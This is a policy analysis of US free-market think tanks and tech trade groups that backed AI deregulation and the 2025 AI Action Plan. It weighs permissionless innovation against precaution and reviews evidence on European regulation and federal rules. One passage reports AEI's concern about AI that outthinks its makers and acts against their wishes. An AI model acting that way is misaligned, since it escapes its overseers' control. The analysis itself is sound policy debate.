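# Free-market think tanks and tech trade groups for broad AI deregulation in the United States

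## Who the groups are and why they praised the AI Action Plan

Eight free-market think tanks and business associations in the United States have argued, in filings to federal agencies and in public statements, that government should remove rules that slow artificial intelligence (AI) and add few new ones. The think tanks are the R Street Institute, the Abundance Institute, the Cato Institute and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). The business associations are NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the US Chamber of Commerce. Adam Thierer of R Street supplied much of the doctrine under the name "permissionless innovation", the view that new technologies should be legal to build and sell by default, with the law dealing with harms as they appear.

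On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published the AI Action Plan, a national strategy that adopted much of this outlook. Most of the eight groups welcomed it within hours, but they liked different parts of it, and some objected to parts that others ignored or defended.

### Four think tanks and four trade associations

The R Street Institute describes itself as a nonpartisan nonprofit that promotes free markets and "limited, effective government". Thierer is its main voice on AI, and he sometimes writes with a colleague, Spence Purnell. The Abundance Institute is a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, and Neil Chilson is its head of AI policy. Its fullest early statement on federal AI policy is *Comment on Request for Information*, which Chilson and Smith (2025) filed in March 2025. Matt Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at Cato, a libertarian institute, responded to the plan.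 Several people at AEI, an older centre-right institute, also wrote or spoke about it, including James Pethokoukis, John Bailey and Will Rinehart, though they did not all stress the same things.

American charities don't have to publish their donors' names, so outsiders can usually learn who funds a think tank only if the think tank, or a foundation that gave it money, chooses or has to disclose the gift.

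The trade associations' interest is plainer, because they exist to represent their members. NetChoice calls itself an association of "leading internet businesses", and those businesses include Amazon, Google and Meta, according to the newsletter item *taking action* (2025). Its director of policy, Patrick Hedger, speaks for it on AI. CCIA represents computing and communications firms, and its senior counsel for innovation policy, Josh Landau, gave its response to the plan. BSA, whose chief executive is Victoria Espinel, represents makers of enterprise software, the programs that businesses buy to run their operations. The Chamber's membership is far wider than technology, so it speaks for companies that buy AI as well as those that sell it. Neil Bradley is the Chamber's chief policy officer, and Michael Richards runs policy at its technology centre.

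### From Biden's order to Trump's plan

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), a set of instructions to federal agencies. It opened with AI's potential for "both promise and peril" and listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security as perils. Most of the order assigned work to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, had 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Labor Department was to publish principles on AI and workers' well-being, and the housing department was to issue guidance on software that screens tenants. The order's main direct demand on companies was that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government.

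Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, but that did not undo what agencies had already written under it. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025).

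In February the White House asked the public for ideas by March 15, in *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), and more than 10,000 comments arrived. The administration had settled on deregulation before anyone filed, which matters for judging what the comments achieved. The formal call, NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, already stated that the plan should ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private innovation.

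### What the plan does about regulation

The plan has 103 recommendations under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The deregulatory core is one short passage near the start. AI, the administration wrote there, is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the text, lists the instructions that follow:

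- The White House science office is to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI. It did so in September 2025.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, is to work with all of them to revise or repeal rules and guidance that "unnecessarily hinder" AI.
- OMB is also to see that agencies weigh a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary AI money, and limit funds where state rules may make the money less effective.
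- The Federal Communications Commission is to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its own duties.
- The administration is to review the investigations that the Federal Trade Commission opened under Biden, along with the commission's past orders, for theories or terms that "unduly burden" AI innovation.

The same passage concedes that states may pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. It gives no test for prudence.

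The infrastructure chapter calls for new exemptions from full environmental review for data centres, federal land to build them on, and possibly a nationwide water permit for them. The innovation chapter also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can try out a product with some rules relaxed while a regulator watches.

None of this repealed a rule by itself, since an agency normally has to go through a rulemaking to change a binding regulation. Much of the plan is also not deregulation. Under the plan, the government would buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". It would fund research into how AI systems work and how to control them, expand the testing of models, and prepare for AI failures in critical services. It would also put public money into manufacturing technologies such as robotics and drones, using the CHIPS Act (the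 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking) and the Defense Production Act, and help assemble packages of American AI for export.

### What each group liked and disliked

NetChoice was the most enthusiastic. Hedger called the difference between the Biden and Trump administrations "effectively night and day". In the same statement, Hedger said Biden's officials had tried to "command and control" the sector, while Trump's were asking where government could help and would otherwise "get out of the way". *Comment for the Record* (Hedger, 2025) quoted the statement three months later. On July 23 NetChoice also praised the plan's "regulatory humility".

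This is a fair description of tone, but it overstates what the two governments imposed. Biden's order worked mostly through guidance and reports, as Hedger's long list of its assignments shows. Hedger also conceded that the voluntary commitments Biden had obtained from AI companies contained "plenty of directionally sound concepts". Trump's plan kept NIST working on standards and model testing.

Bradley's more specific statement, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Commends White House AI Action Plan* (2025), credited the plan with fixing a landscape "hobbled by conflicting state-level laws and activist-driven overreach", with faster permits, and with reliable and affordable energy. In October, Richards (2025) repeated the Chamber's praise but warned that the plan left companies unsure about future limits on models of foreign origin. The origin of an open-source model can be hard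 to determine because people in many countries contribute to these models and build new versions from them.

BSA praised something close to the opposite of deregulation. In BSA's *White House AI Action Plan Helps Further AI Adoption* (2025), Espinel welcomed the plan's training programmes, its simpler government purchasing, and the larger role it gave to NIST and its AI centre in writing standards and evaluation tools, but did not mention red tape. That emphasis makes sense for companies that sell software to banks and hospitals, since cautious customers may buy sooner if they can point to a recognised standard. The White House included Espinel's words in its collection of endorsements, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Landau's response for CCIA (2025) combined both kinds of praise, welcoming fewer barriers to infrastructure and exports, a place for open-source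 models, and new frameworks for AI security.

The think tanks also praised the plan, but they raised the sharpest objections. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* connected the plan's call for a "try-first" culture to permissionless innovation and said the plan "generally embodies" a light-touch approach. It also counted the rule on ideological bias among some "unnecessary regulatory elements". In a statement for the Cato Institute, Mittelsteadt welcomed the review of federal rules and the support for open-source developers but called the bias rule the plan's "biggest error".

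The two institutes had different reasons. Mittelsteadt argued that nobody has a workable definition of objectivity, that technical attempts to contain bias have not yet succeeded, and that foreign customers will not want models shaped by the American government. R Street objected in *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* that the executive order that put the rule into effect, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", left "top-down" and "bias" undefined, so each new administration could read its own politics into the words. Purnell and Thierer, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*, also saw a free-speech problem in officials policing what counts as fair.

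The plan orders NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. R Street pointed out that the words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the framework. NetChoice apparently did not check this, and Hedger's October filing commended the White House for correctly identifying those references as a problem.

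R Street and Cato also disagreed about using federal money to discourage state AI laws. R Street considered this a better way to fight "woke AI" than the procurement rule. Cato's Mittelsteadt expected it to fail because there is probably too little AI grant money to influence a state legislature, and he thought it would divert that money from its best uses.

R Street listed government investment "across the AI technology stack" among the plan's notable recommendations without further comment, and Mittelsteadt's statement did not mention the plan's industrial policy, though free-market groups might be expected to object to it. The objections came mostly from other free-market organizations. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI Action Plan* carried the subtitle "Deregulation on paper, industrial policy in practice?", although it gave Trump credit for the bias rule that Cato and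 R Street disliked. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the plan relied on the CHIPS Act, and cited Scott Lincicome of Cato on Intel, which had been struggling for years before the Biden administration promised it $19 billion.

AEI had different worries. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, approved of dealing with "real-world harms as they emerge", but wrote that the plan was "conspicuously silent" on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, and on machines that might outthink their makers and act against their wishes. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) listed "high-stakes gaps" that might call for more federal involvement, beginning with how little even developers understand their own models. Bailey (2025), in *A Deep Dive Into the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, summarised an AEI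 event where the panel found the plan "directionally right" but thought it said almost nothing about child safety, and doubted that agencies had the staff and money to carry it out. That last doubt is awkward for anyone who wants a smaller government, because agencies need competent people to find and rewrite bad rules, just as they do to write new ones.

### Abundance's federal machinery and what came of it

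Chilson discussed the plan the day after its release with Frazier, Egan and colleagues (2025) on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare. The March 2025 filing is the better guide to what Abundance's experts wanted, though it includes a note that the views are the authors' own. Chilson and Smith wanted the government to do more than leave AI alone. They proposed new mechanisms for the White House to control what agencies did about it.

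The main proposal was an executive order on AI rules, modelled on Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order that underlies the current system of White House regulatory review. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews major draft regulations, would write a benefit-cost rubric for AI. An agency proposing a rule would have to estimate its compliance costs and its effect on competition, show that the rule would reduce a significant and empirically supported risk, name the useful applications it might delay, and consider whether industry standards or liability law would work as well. Federal agencies would send every proposed AI rule to that office and to the vice president's office.

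The Action Plan has no such rubric. Chilson and Smith wanted to screen future rules, but the plan's OMB review covers existing ones.

The match is closer on sandboxes, but still partial. Chilson and Smith wanted a single programme across agencies that would admit companies, broker time-limited agreements with each regulator involved, and use the results to recommend changes in the law. They pointed to a similar scheme in Utah. The plan describes sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence" around the country, with regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission taking part. In March 2026 the administration was still asking Congress to expand sandboxes, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

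The filing also proposed turning the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST, into a depoliticised "AI Standards Institute". The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but it is doubtful that this made it less political. The plan instructs CAISI to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and Chilson and Smith had warned that a standards body suffers when it is drawn into controversial policy decisions. The Wilson Center found that CAISI had published evaluations of several Chinese models by August 2026.

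These resemblances do not establish influence. Chilson and Smith's filing was one of more than 10,000, and the ideas were not new. R Street's filing of the same month pointed to a January 2020 OMB memorandum, from Trump's first term, that told agencies to reduce barriers to AI and consider pilot programmes. The associations' claims to have been heard need the same caution. CCIA announced that the plan included several "CCIA-identified goals", and BSA (2025) set out how far the plan matched BSA's own agenda for AI adoption. BSA had released that agenda in the same week as the plan, too late to have shaped it, though it had made similar recommendations earlier.

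Many of the adopted recommendations have also yet to be fully carried out. In August 2026, the Wilson Center counted seven of the 103 as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify progress on the other 33 from public records.

### Do the groups simply speak for the companies that gain?

Consumer advocates thought the plan favoured the industry that praised it. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called it a "billion-dollar giveaway to Big Tech" in the Washington Examiner, and *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* (Branch, Beller and Slocum, 2025) described a turn from oversight to "aggressive deregulation". In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Ben Winters similarly complained that the plan pursued deregulation "at all costs" and would leave consumers worse off. More than 100 labour,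 environmental, civil rights and academic groups signed a rival "People's AI action plan".

The nonprofit Issue One found that eight of the largest technology companies had spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in 2025 by the time the plan came out, including $13.8 million from Meta, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI action plan raises concerns over people rights amid regulatory rollback*. These figures cover the companies' own lobbying and do not show what any think tank received, or that a donor changed what a researcher wrote. The industry also did not get everything it wanted. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called it a "surprising snub" that the plan left out whether companies may train models on copyrighted work under the fair use doctrine.

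The usual reply is that an argument should be judged on its merits, whoever pays for it, and that some of the groups' positions cut against large firms. Chilson and Smith argue that lawsuits would hurt small and open-source developers most and entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers. R Street makes a similar argument about heavy regulation and open-source AI. Both may well be right, but neither position would hurt a large company, because a limit on developers' liability protects Google as well as start-ups. Lincicome's criticism of the Intel subsidy is better evidence of independence, since a large company would lose money if the argument prevailed. Espinel's and Landau's statements on the plan contain nothing comparable, though trade associations can't be expected to campaign against their members.

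A group's stake in the outcome matters most where readers cannot easily check its evidence. Hedger's October filing argues against European regulation by citing a report in which European start-ups say that 45 percent of their technology costs relate to compliance, and nearly two-thirds are delaying AI plans because of regulatory uncertainty. The report is by Amazon Web Services and a consultancy, Strand Partners, and Amazon is a member of NetChoice. The figures could be accurate, but a legislator should want to see the survey questions, and a second survey by someone with less at stake, before relying on them.

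## Permissionless innovation: the argument and its limits

Many of the groups' positions rest on the argument for permissionless innovation, which readers can check regardless of who funds it. Adam Thierer has made this argument for most of his career, which began in the early 1990s. He worked at Cato and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, before moving to R Street.

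### From internet policy to AI

Thierer traces the doctrine to the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton White House published in July 1997. The framework's first principle was that the private sector should lead. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2024) said that Congress and the Clinton administration had allowed digital technologies to be "born free" and then dealt with problems through flexible rules and negotiations among the parties involved.

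Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. American internet companies therefore grew up without needing prior approval, but also with less exposure to lawsuits than newspapers had. This complicates the case for permissionless innovation, which relies on courts to correct harms after they occur.

Thierer turned the policy into a general theory in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014, revised 2016). He contrasted his view with the precautionary principle, under which a new technology stays restricted until its makers show that it is acceptably safe. He argued that precaution leads to fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. His 2023 paper for the R Street Institute, *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, applied the same contrast to AI. According to the institute's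 summary, precaution treats algorithms as "guilty until proven innocent", though the summary also grants that certain AI risks will need "some safeguards".

### How the argument runs

Thierer lays out the steps of the argument most clearly in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, a 2022 essay on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front. He starts from the premise that regulators can know little in advance. Developers adjust AI systems constantly, and most failures will be mundane and hard to predict, so a rule written early may address the wrong problems. People who want more government involvement often accept this point. In *Radical Optionality*, a paper on governing transformative AI, Winter and Bullock expect effective regulation to be unusually difficult. They cite forecasters who predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25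 percent a year.

Thierer then turns to the losses caused by requiring prior approval. Companies improve products by trial and error, and a rule that forbids the trial also prevents the learning. These losses are hard to see because nobody knows that they would have benefited from a product that never appeared, whereas someone injured by a bad product can complain to a regulator. Rules can also protect large companies from competition. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a January 2026 law review article, Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small rival, said it did not have the means to comply.

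Thierer contrasts these costs with the remedies that already exist. An injured customer can sue for negligence or breach of contract, or join a class action. Agencies can recall products and punish deceptive practices. Voluntary standards and codes of conduct, which he calls "soft law", spread good practice without a statute. Dickinson argues at greater length that the general law of injury, contract, property and crime can deal with AI much as it dealt with earlier inventions. Dickinson also points to work by the legal scholar Anat Lior on private insurance as a partial substitute for regulation. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to charge careless companies more.

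If restricting a technology early sacrifices a lot, and problems can be corrected later, the burden of proof seems to belong to whoever wants to restrict it. In Thierer's view, critics have to weigh the likely damage from a harm against the benefits a restriction would prevent, not just imagine the harm.

The argument is weakest where it relies on remedies after the harm. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if victims can trace the harm to it and it can afford to pay. A company worth $1 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can lose only the $1 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful. Insurance doesn't fully solve this, because insurers cap what they will cover. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* adds that competition pushes companies to underinvest in safety, and that the gravest risks, such as those to national security, fall on people outside the market.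 Existing law works much better against a chatbot that defrauds its customers, because the victims are identifiable and the losses are limited. Even ordinary harms can be hard to prove, however, since a job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, let alone why.

Thierer also cites a 2017 Deloitte finding that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations, which he takes as a sign that government writes rules and then neglects them. But a rule may go unchanged because it works, and Dickinson admires the common law for this stability. The two views are compatible if broad rules stay useful longer than detailed ones. That is plausible, but the Deloitte figure doesn't show it.

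### What Thierer accepts, and his exception

Thierer accepts a fair amount of government involvement in AI. In his 2024 testimony, he wanted existing agencies to apply their powers over recalls, unfair practices and civil rights to AI, and he proposed separate federal legislation on data privacy and driverless cars. He supported NIST's voluntary risk framework, and he wanted any regulation to apply to what a system does rather than the computation behind it. But he opposed a new general regulator or a licensing regime, as he had in a 2023 article against an "FDA for algorithms", written with Neil Chilson, now of the Abundance Institute.

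He also allows an exception for some dangers. In the R Street Institute's 2025 *Weekend Interview*, he said there are "higher grounds" for some variant of the precautionary principle when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". His 2022 essay gave a different list, reserving the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb".

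The change from "or" to "and" means that a harm must meet all five conditions, whereas before it could qualify by being catastrophic, even if it was unlikely. Thierer may just have been speaking loosely in the 2025 interview, and his own examples fit the earlier wording better. In the 2022 essay, he says that autonomous weapons meet the test because their unrestricted use would clearly be catastrophic. He also says that some police profiling software may already meet it, although its harms are hardly catastrophic in the ordinary sense.

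The doctrine's allies define the threshold in other ways. NetChoice would let technologies develop freely unless there is "compelling evidence of serious harm", but the harm need not be immediate or irreversible. A legislator who wanted to adopt the doctrine would first have to choose among these tests, which lead to different results.

### An invented example

Suppose a new AI product would be worth $10 billion a year to the public. A safety review would delay it by two years, at a cost of $20 billion in lost benefits. The product has a 1 percent chance of having a serious flaw, and the review would have a 50 percent chance of catching it.

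If the flaw would cost $500 billion, the review saves 0.5 × 0.01 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion on average. That is far less than the $20 billion the review costs, so Thierer's complaint about unseen costs is correct. If the flaw would cost $10 trillion, the review saves $50 billion on average and is well worth its cost. The review breaks even if the flaw would cost $4 trillion.

Neither case would get a review under the "highly probable" condition, because a 1 percent chance is not highly probable. That is the right result in the first case but a mistake with serious consequences in the second.

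The best defence of the condition is that nobody would really know that the probability was 1 percent. Anyone can attach a small made-up probability to an enormous loss, and regulators who acted on the product of the two could block almost anything. Regulators also have a reason to overestimate danger, since the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but not for a cure they delayed. A demanding threshold offsets that bias. Enormous benefits may also be as hard to foresee as enormous harms. For example, a delayed system might have found treatments worth trillions.

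This is a good reason to distrust weak estimates, but it supports requiring good evidence of a risk rather than a high probability of harm. Engineers can have excellent evidence that a part fails once in a hundred uses, and no one would put that part in an airliner. NetChoice's phrase "compelling evidence" is closer to what the defence justifies, provided that evidence of a small chance of a very large loss can qualify.

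### Whether the two principles have to conflict

Thierer usually argues against a strong form of precaution. He quotes the Wingspread Statement, which came out of a 1998 conference in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, is milder. Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not assign a burden of proof, and a measure that sacrifices too much innovation can hardly be cost-effective.

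Permissionless innovation has a mild form too, in which officials consider the benefits that would be lost before they restrict anything. The two mild forms are compatible because, under both, officials compare the harm of holding back a sound product with the harm of releasing a flawed one, and can decide before the science is certain.

If a flaw in the invented product would cost $500 billion, the review would pay for itself only when a warning sign raised the chance of a flaw from 1 percent to 8 percent. That sign would have to be about nine times as likely to come from a flawed product as from a sound one. If the flaw would cost $10 trillion, the review would be worthwhile even without a warning sign. Skipping it would require reassuring evidence at least two and a half times as likely to come from a sound product as from a flawed one.

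If no available test can distinguish sound products from flawed ones, the decision depends entirely on starting guesses about how likely each possible mistake is and how much harm it would do. Two people whose guesses differ only slightly may then demand opposite policies without either making a logical error. This is probably one reason arguments about AI get heated.

The strong forms of the precautionary principle and permissionless innovation do conflict, because the first would ban a technology until someone proves it safe, regardless of the benefits lost, while the second would ignore any harm that isn't highly probable, even if the harm would be severe.

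Real laws often mix the two approaches. The Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, which summarises a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, gives the European Union's draft AI Act as an example. The draft banned a few uses, such as systems that manipulate people subliminally, but relied on voluntary codes of conduct for many others. Regulatory sandboxes also mix the two. By limiting how many people use a product, and for how long, a regulator limits the damage from a flaw while everyone learns more about the product. This works best for something with a known purpose, such as a diagnostic tool. A regulator can't say how large the losses from a general-purpose model might be, because nobody can list all its uses.

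### Nuclear power and the American internet

Thierer's main cautionary example is nuclear power. In the 2025 interview he said precaution had essentially regulated it "out of existence". That is an exaggeration, since reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, but the United States has completed very few new ones since the mid-1990s. The case illustrates his point about unseen harms well. Coal plants generated some of the power that new reactors might have, and nobody counted the deaths from the resulting air pollution as a harm of nuclear regulation.

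It is less clear how much of the decline regulation caused, because badly managed construction and cheap natural gas also hurt the industry. Thierer himself writes in his 2022 essay that nuclear technology needs some limits even in civilian use. So the example is a warning about too much precaution, but it can't show how much would be too much for AI.

His main example of success is the American internet, which he contrasts with Europe's. In the 2024 testimony he said that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies were American and that it was hard to name any from Europe, which had chosen "heavy-handed technocratic mandates". The gap is real, but Europe differs from the United States in many ways besides regulation.

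### What the European evidence supports

NetChoice's figure that compliance accounts for 45 percent of European start-ups' technology costs is based on surveys that Amazon commissioned. For an earlier edition, Strand Partners surveyed 1,000 members of the public and 1,000 founders, chief executives and other senior managers in each country. The 2026 edition had 34,000 respondents in 17 countries, according to The Next Web's *AWS names 12 European AI startups*.

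The samples are large, but the main weakness is that executives were estimating their own costs. The figure is for compliance in general, so it is weak evidence about AI rules, and it has no American equivalent. It also fits poorly with the claim that regulation falls hardest on small firms. The figure for start-ups is only slightly higher than the one for businesses of all kinds, which was 40 percent in Fortune's *Two-tier AI economy is emerging between startups and corporations* (2025) and 42 percent in Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI*, a summary of the 2026 study.

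A survey by The App Association, another trade group, is more useful because it covered both European and American firms. Nearly 60 percent of small European technology firms said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of small American ones (Jones, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, Semafor, 2025). That gap is noticeable but far smaller than the gap between the two technology industries. In The App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), 15 percent of respondents said regulation significantly hindered AI adoption, and 20 percent said it had no impact.

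Records of companies' actual moves are better evidence than surveys of their intentions. Amazon reports that 38 percent of European start-ups would consider moving abroad to grow. CCIA Europe, the trade association's European arm, launched a 2026 survey with the consultancy DutchBasecamp in which 24 percent of 155 founders were considering moving their headquarters or had already done so, mostly because of regulation. Yet the European Commission's research centre found that only 3.3 to 4.3 percent of venture-backed start-ups had moved their headquarters, according to ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*. That was ten times the rate for comparable firms without venture capital. Both kinds of firm face much the same rules, so investors and access to money probably explain a good part of the movement.

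In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2024) makes the broader case against blaming regulation for Europe's lag. She attributes the American lead to deeper features of the US legal and economic system that Europe has not managed to copy, including a large unified market, deep capital markets, bankruptcy law that forgives failure, and openness to skilled immigrants. The timing supports her argument, since Google and Amazon were already giants when Europe's strict privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* makes the same point about AI, arguing that the AI Act can hardly explain Europe's lag when many of its provisions have yet to take effect.

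Defenders of the regulatory explanation reply that regulation needn't be the only cause. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE 2025) notes that Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed overregulation along with energy costs, fragmented capital markets and low start-up activity. In *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, cites before-and-after research that web traffic and data use fell by 10 to 15 percent because of the GDPR's consent requirements, and says that small firms suffered most from compliance costs. Part of the fall in data use is what the law intended, since people who refuse tracking leave less data behind, but the burden on small firms is a real drawback. Dickinson points out that Bradford herself discusses how badly timed regulation can lock in early designs.

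Regulation has probably slowed some European companies, but Bradford is probably right that it isn't the main reason Europe has no Google. Neither finding is much help to an American legislator considering the next rule. The United States never had a GDPR or an AI Act to repeal, and the benefit of removing its existing rules depends on what they are.

### Variations at Cato and AEI, and the most powerful models

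Cato has long been close to Thierer's position, and it published his 2020 book *Evasive Entrepreneurs*. Cato's technology scholars tend to stress what regulation costs consumers. One of them, Jennifer Huddleston, said at a Broadband Breakfast panel in October 2025 that Europe's newer digital laws largely target American companies and that American consumers bear some of the cost of compliance.

Views at AEI are less uniform. John Bailey has written an essay for AEI on the precautionary principle in AI development. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper arguing that international law obliges states to regulate AI, cites it among works concerned about precaution's effect on innovation. James Pethokoukis had already criticized the Action Plan for not addressing machines smarter than their makers, and in 2026 AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* went further.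 According to that essay, developers used to train a model, test it and release it freely, but Anthropic's Mythos, unveiled that April, "altered the calculus".

In his 2025 statements, Thierer made no such allowance for frontier models, the most capable ones. In the R Street interview he called efforts to limit computing power a "war on computation" and said it "isn't necessarily true" that more powerful systems are more dangerous. That is right as a general statement, because a large model may be harmless and a small one may be built for fraud. But someone has to find out which powerful models are dangerous, and with a new model that usually means testing it before release. If the law may require such testing only once harm is already "highly probable", the tests will often come too late to show that harm was likely.

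## The federal rules they named as barriers

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covered statutes, regulations, guidance, forms and procedures, and set a deadline of October 27. Hundreds of comments arrived. Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* described the request as a twist on traditional lobbying, since the industry could tell the government what not to regulate.

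OSTP reasoned that most federal rules predate modern AI and assume that a person makes each decision, explains it and answers for it. It sorted the resulting problems into five categories:

- Regulatory mismatch: a rule assumes human involvement, for example by requiring human supervision, but an agency could still achieve its purpose by granting a waiver or running a pilot.
- Structural incompatibility: the law needs a human decision-maker and gives the agency no flexibility, so Congress may have to change it.
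- Lack of regulatory clarity: existing law plausibly covers AI, but nobody has explained how.
- Direct hindrance: a rule targets AI itself.
- Organisational factors: agencies lack the staff, skills or awareness to use the flexibility they have.

Direct hindrance is the only kind of barrier that fits the popular picture of government holding AI back. OSTP's one example of it was guidance that stops federal employees from using AI on their work computers, which is an employer's office policy rather than a rule for industry. OSTP also wrote that the country could not realise AI's benefits "through complete de-regulation".

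### Who answered, and what CCIA could not find

CCIA had the fewest complaints about existing federal rules. In *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association*, Landau wrote that the association had "not identified specific regulations" already in effect that harm AI development, and that it knew of no federal privacy law that does. Its worries were about state laws, European privacy law and federal proposals that had not yet taken effect.

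This answer is surprising because the association's members include Google and Meta, and the White House had just invited them to complain. The likely reason is that a company needs almost no federal permission to train a model. Federal rules apply mostly when a bank, hospital or carmaker uses one. The Chamber represents those businesses too, and its filing, which Richards wrote, has about 40 numbered entries. So deregulating AI at the federal level would mostly mean changing the rules for banking, medicine and transport.

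The R Street Institute (2025) also filed a detailed list. BSA (2025) summarised its filing as three requests: more efforts to find barriers and explain how to comply with existing rules, action on problems that cut across industries, and easier government purchasing. In August, BSA had also asked for an end to restrictions on cloud computing and on moving data across borders. Abundance and Cato do not appear to have answered the inquiry. Chilson and Smith's March comment for Abundance was mainly about screening future rules.

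These are the main existing rules that R Street and the Chamber wanted changed:

| Rule | What it requires | The complaint | Change requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal motor vehicle safety standards | Steering wheels, brake pedals, mirrors and other equipment | Carmakers can't certify vehicles designed to have no driver | R Street wants performance standards, and exemptions for at least 100,000 vehicles per maker a year instead of 2,500 |
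| FedRAMP | A security review before federal agencies use a cloud product | Reviews take 6 to 18 months | R Street wants 30 to 90 days for low-risk tools |
| Defense Department cloud approvals | A stricter review for sensitive data | Reviews take 8 to 12 months | Richards wants continuous monitoring in place of one-off approvals |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) software rules | Oversight of software that works as a medical device | Developers can't tell what the rules cover | Richards wants a quick way to confirm that software is exempt |
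| Grid connection rules | An agreement with the grid operator before a power plant connects | Agreements can take five years | R Street wants a faster path for plants that serve AI |
| SR 11-7, guidance on banks' models | Documentation and oversight of models | Low-risk tools get the same treatment as risky ones | Richards wants safe harbors or carve-outs for low-risk models |
| Bank Secrecy Act | Reports of suspicious transactions | Banks don't know whether software may file alone | Richards wants permission for controlled automation, or pilots |
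| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Limits on sharing customers' financial data | Banks hesitate to train models on the data | Richards wants guidance on anonymised data and exceptions for fighting fraud |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for refusing credit | Complex models can't easily supply them | Richards wants an "explainability safe harbor" |

### Cars without steering wheels

The vehicle standards are the groups' best example. A driverless car has to be able to stop, but it doesn't need a brake pedal. R Street wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to set requirements such as staying within a lane, and let carmakers decide how to meet them.

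A carmaker can already ask for an exemption, but the law limits each maker to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. R Street wants Congress to raise that limit, let exemptions last more than five years and require a decision within six months. The cap restricts cheaper or roomier designs that leave out the steering wheel and pedals. A driverless taxi that keeps them needs no exemption from the rules on controls.

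A higher cap would also produce better evidence about safety. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. If 2,500 driverless taxis each covered 50,000 miles a year, they would drive 125 million miles. Human drivers would have one or two fatal accidents over that distance, too few to tell a safe fleet from a dangerous one. A fleet of 100,000 would drive 5 billion miles, where the human rate implies about 60 deaths, enough for a real difference to show. But if the new vehicles were twice as dangerous as human drivers, the larger fleet would cause about 60 extra deaths a year. Raising the cap in steps, as each fleet builds up a record, would reduce that risk.

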